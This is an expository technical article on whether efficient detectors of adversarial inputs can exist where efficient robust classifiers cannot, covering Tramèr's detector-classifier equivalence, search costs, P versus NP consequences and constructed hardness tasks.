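# Whether efficient detectors of adversarial inputs can exist where efficient robust classifiers cannot

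## Detectors, robust classifiers and what "efficient" means

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. Two standard examples are imperceptible noise that fools an image-recognition system and small stickers on a real traffic sign that fool a self-driving car (Montasser, 2023, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*). *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) reports that the best defence at the time on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, got fewer than half of the images right under very small perturbations. Ordinary classifiers got more than 95% of the unaltered images right.

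A robust classifier gives an altered input its correct label. A detector can also reject an input that looks tampered with, giving it no label. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that a good detector yields an equally good classifier against perturbations half as large, and vice versa. Researchers had largely assumed that rejecting was easier than classifying. Both of Tramèr's constructions rely on a search that may take exponential time, so any advantage of detection beyond that factor of two must lie in computing time.

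### Three kinds of risk

Suppose that inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$ come from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A clean input is an input from $\mathcal{D}$ that no attacker has altered. A metric $d$ measures how far apart two inputs are; for bit strings, this is usually Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. The attacker can replace $x$ with any $\hat{x}$ such that $d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is called the perturbation distance. A classifier always outputs a label, whereas a detector can also output the rejection symbol $\bot$ instead of a label.

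Tramèr defines three error rates for a function $f$. Written as probabilities over a random pair $(x,y)$ from $\mathcal{D}$, they are:

- Risk: $R(f) = \Pr[f(x) \neq y]$. This is the ordinary error rate on clean inputs.
- Robust risk: $R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f) = \Pr[\text{some } \hat{x} \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x \text{ has } f(\hat{x}) \neq y]$. A classifier succeeds on $x$ only if it labels every point within $\epsilon$ correctly, $x$ itself included.
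- Robust risk with detection: $R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \Pr[f(x) \neq y, \text{ or some } \hat{x} \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x \text{ has } f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}]$. A detector succeeds on $x$ if it labels the clean input correctly and either rejects or correctly labels everything within $\epsilon$.

For example, suppose a detector labels 950 of 1,000 clean images correctly, mislabels 20 and rejects 30, so its risk is 5%. For 100 of the 950, the attacker can find a nearby image that the detector accepts and mislabels. For another 400, the attacker can at worst trigger a rejection, which counts as a success for the detector. The robust risk with detection is therefore 15%. A classifier that had to label the rejected images might well mislabel many of those 400 too.

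The 30 rejected clean images count as errors. Without this rule, a function that answers $\bot$ to everything would score perfectly, since no attacker could make it output a wrong label. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) adopts the same convention and gives another reason for it. If a rejection never counted against the defender, the risk under attack could be lower than the risk with no attacker, which makes no sense for a worst-case measure.

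Throughout, $y$ is the label of the clean input, and it stays fixed while the attacker changes $\hat{x}$. An alternative definition compares $f(\hat{x})$ with the true label of $\hat{x}$. Garg and colleagues discuss this alternative and observe that the two definitions agree when small changes to the input do not change its true label, as one expects for images and speech.

A robust classifier at $\epsilon$ is then a classifier with small $R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}$ (say, at most 1%), and a robust detector at $\epsilon$ is a detector with small $R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}$. The two robust risks are equal for any function that never outputs $\bot$. Every robust classifier at $\epsilon$ is therefore also a robust detector at $\epsilon$, so robust detection is never harder than robust classification at the same distance.

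### Samples, training time and answering time

Building and running a defence uses at least three resources: labelled training examples, training time, and the time to process a single input after training.

Montasser defines the sample complexity of robust learning as the smallest number of independent examples from which some learning rule, with high probability, produces a predictor whose robust risk is close to the best in a given class. This definition doesn't limit the rule's running time. Requiring robustness can raise the number of examples needed. Bubeck and colleagues cite a task with two well-separated Gaussian distributions in $d$ dimensions, where ordinary learning needs only one example but robust learning needs on the order of $\sqrt{d}$.

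They also show that, for a broad range of tasks, a shortage of data can't be the only obstacle to robust learning. Suppose the learner has a finite list of candidate classifiers, one of which is robust. It can count each candidate's robust errors on the sample and keep the one with the fewest. The number of examples this needs grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list, so a list of $2^d$ candidates needs roughly $d$ examples, but going through the list takes $2^d$ steps.

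Training time and answering time also come apart. A developer pays for training once, and pays for answering again with every input. Tramèr's constructions leave training alone: they take a finished detector or classifier, treat it as a black box, and add a search each time an input arrives. They need no extra training examples, and the entire extra cost falls on answering. Later work has made the split explicit. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, give the defender separate budgets for training and for computation after the input arrives. (Their attacker may submit any input at all, near a clean one or far from it, so Tramèr's reduction does not apply to their model.)

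"Efficient" means running in time polynomial in the input length $n$. The definition applies to a family of tasks, one for each $n$, because it concerns how running time grows. An algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps is efficient, but one that takes $2^n$ steps is not; at $n = 300$, the second needs more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. The standard is crude, since it admits a useless algorithm that takes $n^{20}$ steps and doesn't strictly apply to a dataset whose images all have one fixed size. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, warn that they use polynomial time as a coarse proxy, which is reasonable when the aim is to find out whether a phenomenon can occur.

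### Existence and learnability

Bubeck and colleagues list four possible reasons for failing to train a robust classifier: none exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has discovered the right algorithm yet. Degwekar and colleagues' longer list includes the case where robust classifiers exist but all are slow.

This extra case is easy to confuse with the case where training takes too much computation. The claim that no efficient robust classifier exists covers every fast program, including those containing a useful secret that no amount of training would have uncovered. The claim that an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn is much weaker. For example, a task's labels might depend on a secret key. A program with the key built in can label inputs quickly and may do so robustly, but if the examples don't reveal the key, no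 efficient learner can find that program. Degwekar and colleagues construct both tasks that have no efficient robust classifier and tasks that have one that is hard to learn.

An efficient robust classifier may exist even if it is hard to learn, in which case whoever designed the task could still provide one. If no efficient robust classifier exists, none can be learned efficiently either. A result showing only that training is hard therefore doesn't settle whether one exists.

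### Attackers with and without limits

In the formulas for robust risk, it is enough that some harmful perturbation $\hat{x}$ exists, regardless of how anyone would find it. This amounts to assuming an unbounded attacker, who finds any harmful perturbation that exists. A bounded attacker can only carry out efficient computations.

Garg and colleagues make the distinction precise with a game modeled on cryptographic security definitions. A challenger trains a classifier $h$, draws a fresh clean example and gives it to the attacker with its label. The attacker may query $h$ and draw more samples from the distribution, then submits an input within the permitted distance of the example. If the attacker changed the example, it wins when $h$ outputs a wrong label instead of rejecting. If the attacker left the example unchanged, it wins when $h$ outputs anything other than the correct label, including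 a rejection. The adversarial risk against a class of attackers is the highest winning probability of any attacker in the class. For computationally unbounded attackers, this equals the robust risk with detection. For bounded attackers it can be far lower, because a harmful perturbation may exist but be infeasible to compute.

A guarantee for a detector is strongest if it holds against unbounded attackers, but an impossibility result for classifiers is strongest if a bounded attacker is enough to defeat them, since a perturbation that nobody can find poses little threat. Degwekar and colleagues therefore require an efficient algorithm that produces the harmful inputs. The same algorithm must work against every efficient classifier and reduce each one's accuracy on a two-label task to essentially chance.

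### Some terms from cryptography and coding theory

Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test accepts samples from each with probabilities that differ by a negligible amount. A negligible amount eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$, as $2^{-n}$ does. Random strings are distinguishable from random strings with an even number of 1s, because a test that accepts only strings with an even number of 1s accepts half of the first group and all of the second.

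A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert: no efficient algorithm recovers a suitable input from a random output with more than negligible probability. The usual candidate is multiplication of primes. It is easy to compute $53 \times 61 = 3233$, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover two primes with hundreds of digits from their product on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and Degwekar and colleagues describe their existence as a minimal assumption in cryptography.

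A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that is computationally indistinguishable from a random one. With 3-bit seeds and 6-bit outputs, the generator can produce at most 8 of the 64 possible strings, so anyone can distinguish its outputs from random strings by listing them. With 300-bit seeds and 600-bit outputs, it can produce an even smaller fraction of the possible strings, so its output distribution is almost as different from the uniform distribution as it can be. But the list is now too long to write out, and if the generator is secure, no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from random strings.

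A linear code is a set of bit strings, called codewords, that is closed under bitwise addition (where $1+1=0$). A string belongs to the code exactly when it satisfies a fixed list of parity checks, which are equations stating that certain bits add up to 0. For example, the strings 000, 011, 101 and 110 form a linear code with the single parity check $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 0$.

The minimum distance of a code is the smallest number of positions in which two different codewords differ. In the three-bit example it is 2. Flipping the first bit of 011 gives 111, which fails the parity check, so the error is detected. But 111 is also one flip away from 101 and 110, so the original codeword cannot be determined. The Hamming code with 7-bit codewords has minimum distance 3, which is enough to detect any two flips or correct any single one. In general, a code with minimum distance $\Delta$ can detect up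 to $\Delta - 1$ flips or correct up to half that number, rounded down.

This is the same factor of two as in Tramèr's theorem. Codes also show how detection might take less computing time than correction. Detecting an error takes one pass through the parity checks, which is fast even for very long strings. Correcting it means finding the nearest codeword. Some codes have structure that makes this fast, but nobody knows an efficient method for a random linear code, and cryptographers rely on the closely related assumption that learning parity with noise is hard.

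### The question, stated exactly

Is there a computational separation, meaning a family of classification tasks, with a metric and a perturbation distance $\epsilon$, that has an efficient robust detector at $\epsilon$ but no efficient robust classifier at $\epsilon/2$? Some polynomial-time $f_{\text{det}}$ would have to achieve $R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f_{\text{det}}) \le 0.01$, say, while every polynomial-time $f_{\text{clf}}$ has $R^{\epsilon/2}_{\text{adv}}(f_{\text{clf}})$ above some clearly larger constant. "Efficient" here refers to the time taken to answer, and "no efficient robust classifier" means that none exists. Whether a detector can be learned efficiently when a robust classifier cannot is a separate question.

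Comparing detectors and classifiers at the same $\epsilon$ would be unfair, because a point may lie within $\epsilon$ of two clean inputs with different labels, and then no algorithm, however slow, can label it correctly for both. At $\epsilon/2$, Tramèr's construction guarantees a classifier that is as robust as the detector is at $\epsilon$, so if every efficient classifier fails to match it, the only possible reason is lack of computation time.

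All of the difficulty in such a task must come from inputs that the attacker has altered. If we replace each of the efficient detector's rejections with an arbitrary label, we get an efficient classifier that labels almost every clean input correctly.

Tramèr names an efficient version of the reduction as the main open problem, and considers one implausible, at least by the same method. But the failure of one proof method wouldn't show that efficient detectors can exist where efficient robust classifiers cannot. Existing hardness results for robust classifiers don't answer the question either. Tramèr points out that they don't extend to detectors through the reduction, because an efficient detector for one of those tasks would imply only a slow robust classifier, which the results don't rule out.

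## The proofs that each can be built from the other

Tramèr's equivalence consists of two theorems. Theorem 4 turns a detector at $\epsilon$ into a classifier at $\epsilon/2$, and Theorem 5 does the reverse. Both proofs follow the reasoning behind error-correcting codes, so a small code makes a good running example.

A code whose only codewords are 0000000 and 1111111 can serve as a classification task. The data distribution produces each codeword half the time, with labels 0 and 1 respectively, and distance is the number of flipped bits. Suppose a detector labels these two strings correctly and rejects the other 126. An attacker needs seven flips to turn one codeword into the other, so the detector rejects any codeword with one to six flipped bits and is therefore robust at $\epsilon = 6$.

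### From a detector to a classifier

Let $f_{\text{det}}$ be a detector with risk $\alpha$ and robust risk with detection $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$. Tramèr builds a classifier $f_{\text{clf}}$ that handles an input $\hat{x}$ as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects, search the points within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for some $x'$ that the detector accepts, and output $f_{\text{det}}(x')$.
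3. If no such point exists, output a random label.

Suppose an attacker flips three bits of 0000000 to get 1011000. The detector rejects this string, so the classifier searches the 64 strings within three flips of it ($1 + 7 + 21 + 35$). One of them is 0000000. The other codeword, 1111111, is four flips away, so the search can only end at 0000000, and the classifier correctly outputs 0. After a fourth flip, the string would be closer to 1111111 and the classifier would get it wrong, but the guarantee only covers $\epsilon/2 = 3$ flips.

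In the general proof, if the new classifier fails on a clean input $x$ with label $y$, some $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$ gets a wrong label. One of the three steps must have produced that label.

- If it was step 1, the detector itself accepts and mislabels $\hat{x}$, which is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$.
- If it was step 2, the detector mislabels $x'$. By the triangle inequality, $d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$, so the detector mislabels a point within $\epsilon$ of $x$.
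- If it was step 3, the detector rejects everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. That includes $x$ itself, and rejecting a clean input counts as an error.

So whenever the classifier fails on $x$ at distance $\epsilon/2$, the detector fails on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$. Averaging over the distribution gives $R^{\epsilon/2}_{\text{adv}}(f_{\text{clf}}) \le \beta$. The risk on clean inputs is at most $\alpha$, because the classifier copies every label the detector gives.

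The search can return any accepted point, even one that the data distribution never produces, so it doesn't have to recover the original $x$. If the detector is robust on $x$, an accepted $x'$ amounts to a proof of the correct label. All the difficulty is in finding $x'$, since anyone can check it by running the detector once and measuring one distance.

### From a classifier to a detector

Let $f_{\text{clf}}$ be a classifier with robust risk $\beta$ at $\epsilon/2$. The detector of Theorem 5 uses the classifier to label $\hat{x}$, then searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for a point that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects $\hat{x}$. Otherwise it outputs the label.

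On seven-bit strings, a majority vote over the bits is a robust classifier at distance 3. The string 0000001 gets label 0, but three more flips can give it four 1s and change the label, so the detector rejects it. It rejects every string with between one and six 1s for the same reason. Only 0000000 and 1111111 need four flips to change label, so the construction accepts only those two strings and is the same detector as the one at the start of this example.

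The proof starts from a clean input $x$ with label $y$ on which the classifier is robust at $\epsilon/2$. The classifier outputs $y$ everywhere within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, so the detector accepts $x$ and labels it correctly. Suppose an attacker could find an $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$ that the detector accepts with a wrong label $\hat{y}$. The detector accepts $\hat{x}$ only if the classifier outputs $\hat{y}$ everywhere within $\epsilon/2$ of it. A point halfway between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of both, so the classifier would have to output both $y$ and $\hat{y}$ there. This is a contradiction, so no such $\hat{x}$ exists.

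Unlike the construction in Theorem 4, this one can reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of clean images correctly but is robust at $\epsilon/2$ on only 60%. The detector labels exactly 60% of clean images correctly, because it rejects the 30% that the classifier labels correctly but that have a differently labeled input within $\epsilon/2$.

Why search at half the distance, and not a third or two thirds? Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, let the search distance vary. Their detector rejects every input within $\delta\epsilon$ of a change of label, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. It accepts a clean input only if the classifier is robust there at $\delta\epsilon$. To slip past it, an attacker must reach a point that is itself more than $\delta\epsilon$ from any change of label, and can do so only if the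 classifier's label changes within the first $(1-\delta)\epsilon$ of the way. The classifier must therefore be robust at whichever is larger, $\delta\epsilon$ or $(1-\delta)\epsilon$. The larger of the two is smallest when $\delta = 1/2$, which is Theorem 5. Chen and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight on some simple data distributions, so a cleverer rejection rule can't beat the factor of two in general. (The seven-bit strings already suggest as much: majority vote is robust at 3, but no detector can be robust at 7, since seven flips turn one clean input into the other.)

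### What the distance has to satisfy

Step 2 of the first proof relies on the triangle inequality, which guarantees that two changes of size $\epsilon/2$, one by the attacker and one by the search, add up to a change of at most $\epsilon$. The detector's guarantee covers a change of that size. Tramèr points to adversarial patches as a case where this bound fails. A patch is a block of adjacent pixels that the attacker may overwrite, and its size is the number of pixels in the block. Suppose the attacker patches the top left corner of an image and the search then changes a block in the bottom right. Each block is small, but a single block that covers both corners is nearly the whole image, so a guarantee against patches of twice the size doesn't cover the combined change.

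The proof of Theorem 5 needs the halfway point $x^*$. Not every metric space has one, so Tramèr's statement of the theorem for an arbitrary metric is slightly too broad. On the seven-bit strings with $\epsilon = 7$, majority vote is still robust at $\epsilon/2 = 3.5$, since nobody can flip half a bit. The theorem would then imply a detector robust at 7, which is impossible. The proof fails because no string lies within three flips of both 0000000 and 1111111. The gap is easy to repair, because real-valued inputs under the usual norms always have halfway points, and bit strings have close enough ones whenever $\epsilon$ is even.

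### What the search costs

Both constructions leave training unchanged, so all the extra computation is in the search. Checking 64 strings takes almost no time, but with 301-bit codewords, the same code has $2^{300}$ strings within 150 flips. For a neural network with real-valued inputs, the search is a non-convex optimisation problem, so methods that improve a solution step by step can get stuck far from the best one.

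A task can be easy even when the search is slow. For the 301-bit code, counting the 1s and taking the majority requires one pass through the string and gives the same answers as the search. The proof of Theorem 4 can't use this shortcut because it has to work for every detector and can't rely on the details of this one.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, establish how hard the search is in the worst case for ReLU networks, which combine additions, multiplications by constants and the function $\max(x, 0)$. Their results use two classes of problems: NP, whose solutions an efficient program can check, and P, which an efficient program can solve. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because an efficient algorithm for one of them would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm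 exists, i.e. that P ≠ NP.

Marro and Lombardi prove that it is NP-complete to decide, for a given ReLU network, input and distance, whether some input within that distance gets a different label. This is the search in Theorem 5. The proof takes a logical formula over $n$ true-or-false variables and builds a network with $n$ inputs. At the point $(\tfrac12, \ldots, \tfrac12)$ the network outputs 0. Everywhere else it treats each coordinate above $\tfrac12$ as true and the others as false, and it outputs 1 if that assignment makes the formula true. If the attacker may change each coordinate by up to $\tfrac12$, every assignment is within reach. A nearby change of label therefore exists exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, and deciding that is a standard NP-complete problem.

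The same network also settles the worst case for Theorem 4. If we treat an output of 0 as a rejection, finding a nearby accepted input means finding an assignment that makes the formula true.

These networks do not establish a computational separation, because they encode arbitrary formulas and nothing makes them robust on any data distribution. When the classifier in Theorem 4 searches near a clean input on which the detector is robust, it has two advantages over a solver of arbitrary formulas. An accepted point is guaranteed to exist, because the clean input is one, and all accepted points within the search radius have the same label. The classifier only has to output that label, and in the repetition code a majority vote finds it without any search. A separation requires a task where the search stays hard despite both advantages.

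### Defending during training and defending when answering

Marro and Lombardi also study the defender's problem during training, which is to decide whether a given network has parameters that make it give the same label to everything near a given input. They prove that this problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, the class of problems that involve deciding whether some choice works against every reply. Most theorists believe that this class is strictly larger than NP, and that even a machine that solved NP problems instantly couldn't solve all of its problems efficiently. If they are right, training a robust network is harder in the worst case than attacking one. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this helps explain why attackers have broken so many published defences.

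Counter-Attack, a defence applied at inference time, reverses the imbalance between attacker and defender. It runs an attack on each incoming input and flags the input if the attack finds a differently labelled input within $\epsilon$. If the attack is exact, Counter-Attack flags every adversarial example within $\epsilon$ of its clean original, because the original is itself a nearby input with a different label. Running the defence is NP-hard in the worst case. To fool it with a larger perturbation, an attacker must find a mislabelled input whose neighbours within $\epsilon$ all share the wrong label, and that problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete.

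Counter-Attack is close to Theorem 5, but it searches at $\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon/2$. It accepts a clean input only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within $\epsilon$ of it. Its robust risk with detection at $\epsilon$ is therefore exactly the classifier's robust risk at $\epsilon$ without a rejection option. The defence replaces wrong answers under attack with refusals of clean inputs. That may well be a good trade, but it doesn't extend the distance at which the system is robust, as searching at $\epsilon/2$ would.

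These hardness results all concern the worst case, and the search is often manageable on small networks. Marro and Lombardi compared a pool of seven fast attacks with an exact solver, on networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters and about 2,300 images from each of two datasets. On average, the attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest change of label by only 2% to 5%. This is encouraging for a fast version of Theorem 5, but the networks were tiny and the images were ordinary test images. A real attacker could look for inputs on which the fast search does badly.

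### If P = NP, there is no separation

Marro and Lombardi prove that attacking any polynomial-time classifier is a problem in NP. Together with Tramèr's theorems, this limits what can be proved about a separation. The argument below is deduced from the two papers but appears in neither.

Suppose that P = NP, and take any efficient detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. Assume also that an efficient program can test whether two inputs are within $\epsilon/2$ of each other, that inputs have finite precision, and that there aren't exponentially many labels. When the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier checks for each label $y$ in turn whether there is an $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ to which the detector gives the label $y$. Each of these problems is in NP, since a proposed $x'$ can be verified quickly, so an efficient program can solve them all if P = NP. The classifier outputs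 the first label for which such an $x'$ exists, or a random label if there is none. This is the classifier of Theorem 4, with the same guarantee, and it now runs in polynomial time.

If P = NP, every task with an efficient robust detector at $\epsilon$ also has an efficient robust classifier at $\epsilon/2$. The search in Theorem 5 becomes efficient in the same way. Proving a separation without assumptions would therefore prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem, so any separation within reach today must assume at least P ≠ NP.

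A proof that efficient detectors can exist where efficient robust classifiers cannot would probably have to assume more than P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP only guarantees that every efficient algorithm fails on some instances of an NP-complete problem, and those instances could be rare and hard to produce. The proof must show that every efficient classifier fails near a sizeable share of the inputs that the data distribution produces. Assumptions about typical instances, such as the hardness of learning parity with noise, are better suited to showing this.

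### Which limits on classifiers also apply to detectors

Theorem 4 extends to detectors any limit that holds for all classifiers, however slow. Tramèr gives three examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust classification can require more training examples than ordinary classification. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that on some tasks, high accuracy on clean inputs forces low accuracy under attack. Tramèr and Boneh proved, also in 2019, that increasing robustness to one type of perturbation can reduce robustness to another. All three limits apply to detectors because the classifier built from a detector in Theorem 4 needs no extra training examples and is allowed to be slow.

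A lower bound on the robust risk of classifiers implies the same bound for detectors at twice the distance. Suppose that every classifier with risk at most $\alpha$ has robust risk at least $\beta$ at $\epsilon$. If some detector with risk at most $\alpha$ had robust risk with detection below $\beta$ at $2\epsilon$, Theorem 4 would turn it into a classifier that contradicts this assumption. Every detector with risk at most $\alpha$ therefore has robust risk with detection of at least $\beta$ at $2\epsilon$. Tramèr's paper has $\epsilon/2$ here instead of $2\epsilon$, which is a stronger claim that Theorem 4 doesn't support.

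Limits that hold only for efficient classifiers don't transfer, because the classifier that Theorem 4 builds may be slow.

### Faster versions of Theorem 5

Much of the later work that builds on Tramèr's theorems starts from a classifier and looks for a more efficient way to decide when to reject an input. Tramèr already describes one, which uses a certifiably robust classifier. Such a classifier comes with an efficient check that can prove, for some inputs, that the label is constant within a given distance. The detector runs this check at $\epsilon/2$ in place of the search in Theorem 5, and rejects whenever the check fails. The proof still works because every accepted input has a constant label within $\epsilon/2$. But the check can also fail on inputs where the label is constant, so the detector rejects more clean inputs than an exact search would.

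Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, consider Tramèr's construction too expensive to deploy and replace the search with an inequality. A network's Lipschitz constant $L$ bounds how much its scores can change per unit of change in the input. The margin $q(x)$ is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. A successful attack on $x$ first has to use up the margin of the correct label and then build a margin for the wrong one. Measured in Euclidean distance, an attack of size $\epsilon$ can't shift the gap between two scores by more than $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$, so

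$$q(\hat{x}) \le \sqrt{2}L\epsilon - q(x).$$

The defender doesn't know $q(x)$, but $q(x)$ can't be negative, so rejecting every input with a margin below $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$ catches every successful attack. Measuring the margin takes one run of the network. On SortNet, an architecture whose Lipschitz constant is 1 by design, the rule also rejected 10.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 58.5% at $\epsilon = 0.5$.

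Like Counter-Attack, this rule works at the full $\epsilon$. Every clean input it accepts has a margin large enough to make the classifier robust at $\epsilon$ there anyway. The inequality would also support a version with half the threshold. If a clean input has a margin above $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon/2$, any successful attack on it ends up with a margin below $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon/2$, so the detector would accept the clean input and reject the attack. This matches Theorem 5, including its factor of two. The lower threshold would reject fewer clean images, but attacks on images with smaller margins could get through.

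A useful value of $L$ is hard to find for ordinary networks. According to *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024), computing the Lipschitz constant of a deep network exactly is NP-hard, and Zhang and colleagues describe the numerical bounds for standard networks as vacuous. They instead estimate a local value from points near the input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, this rejected every attack they tried at $\epsilon = 0.1$, along with about 30% of clean images. The formal guarantee covered about three quarters of the attacks. Only an experimenter can tell which rejections it covers, because that depends on the margin of the clean original, which a defender in the field never sees.

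*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses Theorem 5 to reduce the number of training examples needed. It combines rejection with transduction, where the learner sees the test inputs, possibly already altered, before labeling them. Suppose a classifier correctly labels everything within $\epsilon/3$ of the point one third of the way from a clean test input to its altered version. That region reaches two thirds of the way to the altered input, where it meets the region within $\epsilon/3$ of the altered input. If the detector rejects any altered input when the classifier's label changes within this second region, every altered input it accepts must be labeled correctly.

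Earlier work on transduction without rejection needed a classifier in the chosen class with no robust errors at $2\epsilon$. Palumbo and colleagues need one only at $2\epsilon/3$. In their bound, the number of examples grows linearly with the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a class of classifiers is, whereas their bound for rejection alone grows exponentially. But the learner doesn't know where the clean inputs were, so it looks for a classifier that is robust everywhere the intermediate points could be, and it may not find one. The construction is also computationally inefficient.

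Palumbo and colleagues' practical version replaces the exact search with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that follows the network's gradients. It reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Robust accuracy fell to 51.6% without the rejection step but only to 72.5% without training on the test inputs, so rejection accounted for nearly all of the gain. The approximate search can miss a change of label and accept an input that the construction in Theorem 5 would have rejected, so these figures hold only for the attacks that the researchers tried.

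### Can Theorem 4 be made efficient?

None of these methods bears directly on a separation. An efficient version of Theorem 5 would show that efficient robust classifiers give efficient robust detectors, but efficient detectors could still exist where efficient classifiers don't. Ruling out a separation would require an efficient version of Theorem 4.

In *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022) instead remove rejections by passing the input to another classifier when one abstains. They start from a learning algorithm whose classifiers are robust at $2\gamma$ on only a small fraction of the data, say 10%. Each classifier answers only if it gives the same label to every possible clean original within $\gamma$ of the input. They train each new classifier on the data where an attacker could make all the earlier ones abstain. With 53 rounds, the chain has a robust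 risk of at most 1% at $\gamma$. This method again loses a factor of two in the radius, and it again requires a search, because every classifier in the chain has to check all the points within $\gamma$ before it answers. It also needs a learning algorithm that it can call repeatedly on new selections of the data, whereas Theorem 4 needs only one finished detector.

Tramèr doubts that the reduction can be made efficient because of the search in step 2 of Theorem 4, which amounts to finding the nearest codeword. An efficient version that worked for every detector would have to do this efficiently for every code whose errors are easy to detect. Such codes include random linear codes, for which no efficient method is known.

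A counting argument shows that an efficient method cannot turn every detector into a robust classifier if it uses the detector only as a black box, feeding it inputs and reading its outputs. Suppose the clean inputs are $2^{n/10}$ random strings of $n$ bits, each with a random label, and the detector accepts exactly these strings and returns their labels. For large $n$, any two of them almost certainly differ in more than $n/5$ positions, so the detector is robust at $\epsilon = n/5$. Suppose a classifier then receives a clean input with $n/10$ random bits flipped and must recover the original's label. Since the labels are random, it can learn this one only by seeing the original string in training or submitting it to the detector. The training set covers a negligible fraction of the clean inputs, and the original is one of exponentially many equally likely candidates, so an efficient program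 can do no better than guess.

The detector is a lookup table with $2^{n/10}$ entries, far too large for an efficient program, so this isn't a separation. But it does rule out an efficient version of Theorem 4 that treats the detector as a black box and works for every task. An efficient reduction would have to depend on the detector's code or on some structure in the data.

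## Constructed tasks where detecting is as hard as classifying

Three papers from 2018 and 2019 construct tasks that a slow classifier can solve robustly but on which efficient classifiers, or at least efficiently learned ones, do no better than chance under attack. All three add a coordinate to the clean input that reveals the label, and the attacker then changes that coordinate. Tramèr observes only that Theorem 4 leaves open whether detectors also fail on these tasks. A direct argument, which follows from the published constructions but appears in none of the papers, shows that detectors do fail, so none of these tasks computationally separates detection from classification.

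### A coordinate that gives away the label

The simplest version comes from Degwekar and colleagues. It starts with a function $g$ that maps $n$-bit strings to single bits and is average-case hard, meaning that no efficient program can predict $g(x)$ for a random $x$ noticeably better than a coin flip. A clean input with label $y$ is

$$(y,\ \text{Encode}(x,\ g(x) \oplus y)),$$

where $x$ is random, $\oplus$ is addition of bits with $1 \oplus 1 = 0$, and Encode is an error-correcting code with a fast decoder. The last encoded bit is therefore $g(x)$ if the label is 0 and the opposite bit if the label is 1.

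Suppose that $x = 101$ and $g(101) = 1$. The clean input with label 0 is a 0 followed by the encoding of 1011, and the one with label 1 is a 1 followed by the encoding of 1010. A classifier that copies the first bit gets every clean input right. If an attacker flips the first bit of the input with label 0, the result is a 1 followed by the encoding of 1011. The only sign of tampering is that the last encoded bit is 1 when it should be 0, and knowing that requires computing $g(101)$.

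A slow classifier can ignore the first bit, decode the rest, compute $g(x)$ and compare it with the last encoded bit. The code has length $m$, proportional to $n$, and corrects up to $m/8$ flips, so this classifier is robust at $m/8$. Without the code, an attacker could change a bit of $x$, and even a slow classifier would compute $g$ at the wrong point. An efficient classifier can only guess once the attacker overwrites the first bit with a 0, because doing better would require predicting $g(x)$.

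This result needs no unproven assumption. There are so many more functions on $n$ bits than short programs that a randomly chosen $g$ is likely to be hard enough. However, generating the data requires computing $g$, so no efficient program can generate them.

Degwekar and colleagues remove this drawback with a one-way permutation $f$, which is a one-way function that maps each $n$-bit string to a different $n$-bit string, and a hard-core bit $b(x)$, which is easy to compute from $x$ but which no efficient program can guess from $f(x)$ noticeably better than chance. The clean input becomes $(y, \text{Encode}(f(x), b(x) \oplus y))$. Whoever generates the data picks $x$ first and can easily compute $f(x)$ and $b(x)$. A classifier gets only $f(x)$ and would have to recover $x$ from it. A slow classifier can do this by trying every $x$, because only one produces the given $f(x)$.

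### The five worlds

Degwekar and colleagues organise such results into five possible worlds of robust learning:

1. No robust classifier exists, however slow.
2. Robust classifiers exist, but all of them are slow.
3. Efficient robust classifiers exist, but learning one takes too many examples.
4. Efficient robust classifiers exist and a modest number of examples is enough to find one, but training takes too much computation.
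5. Efficient robust classifiers exist and an efficient algorithm can learn them, though perhaps nobody has discovered it yet.

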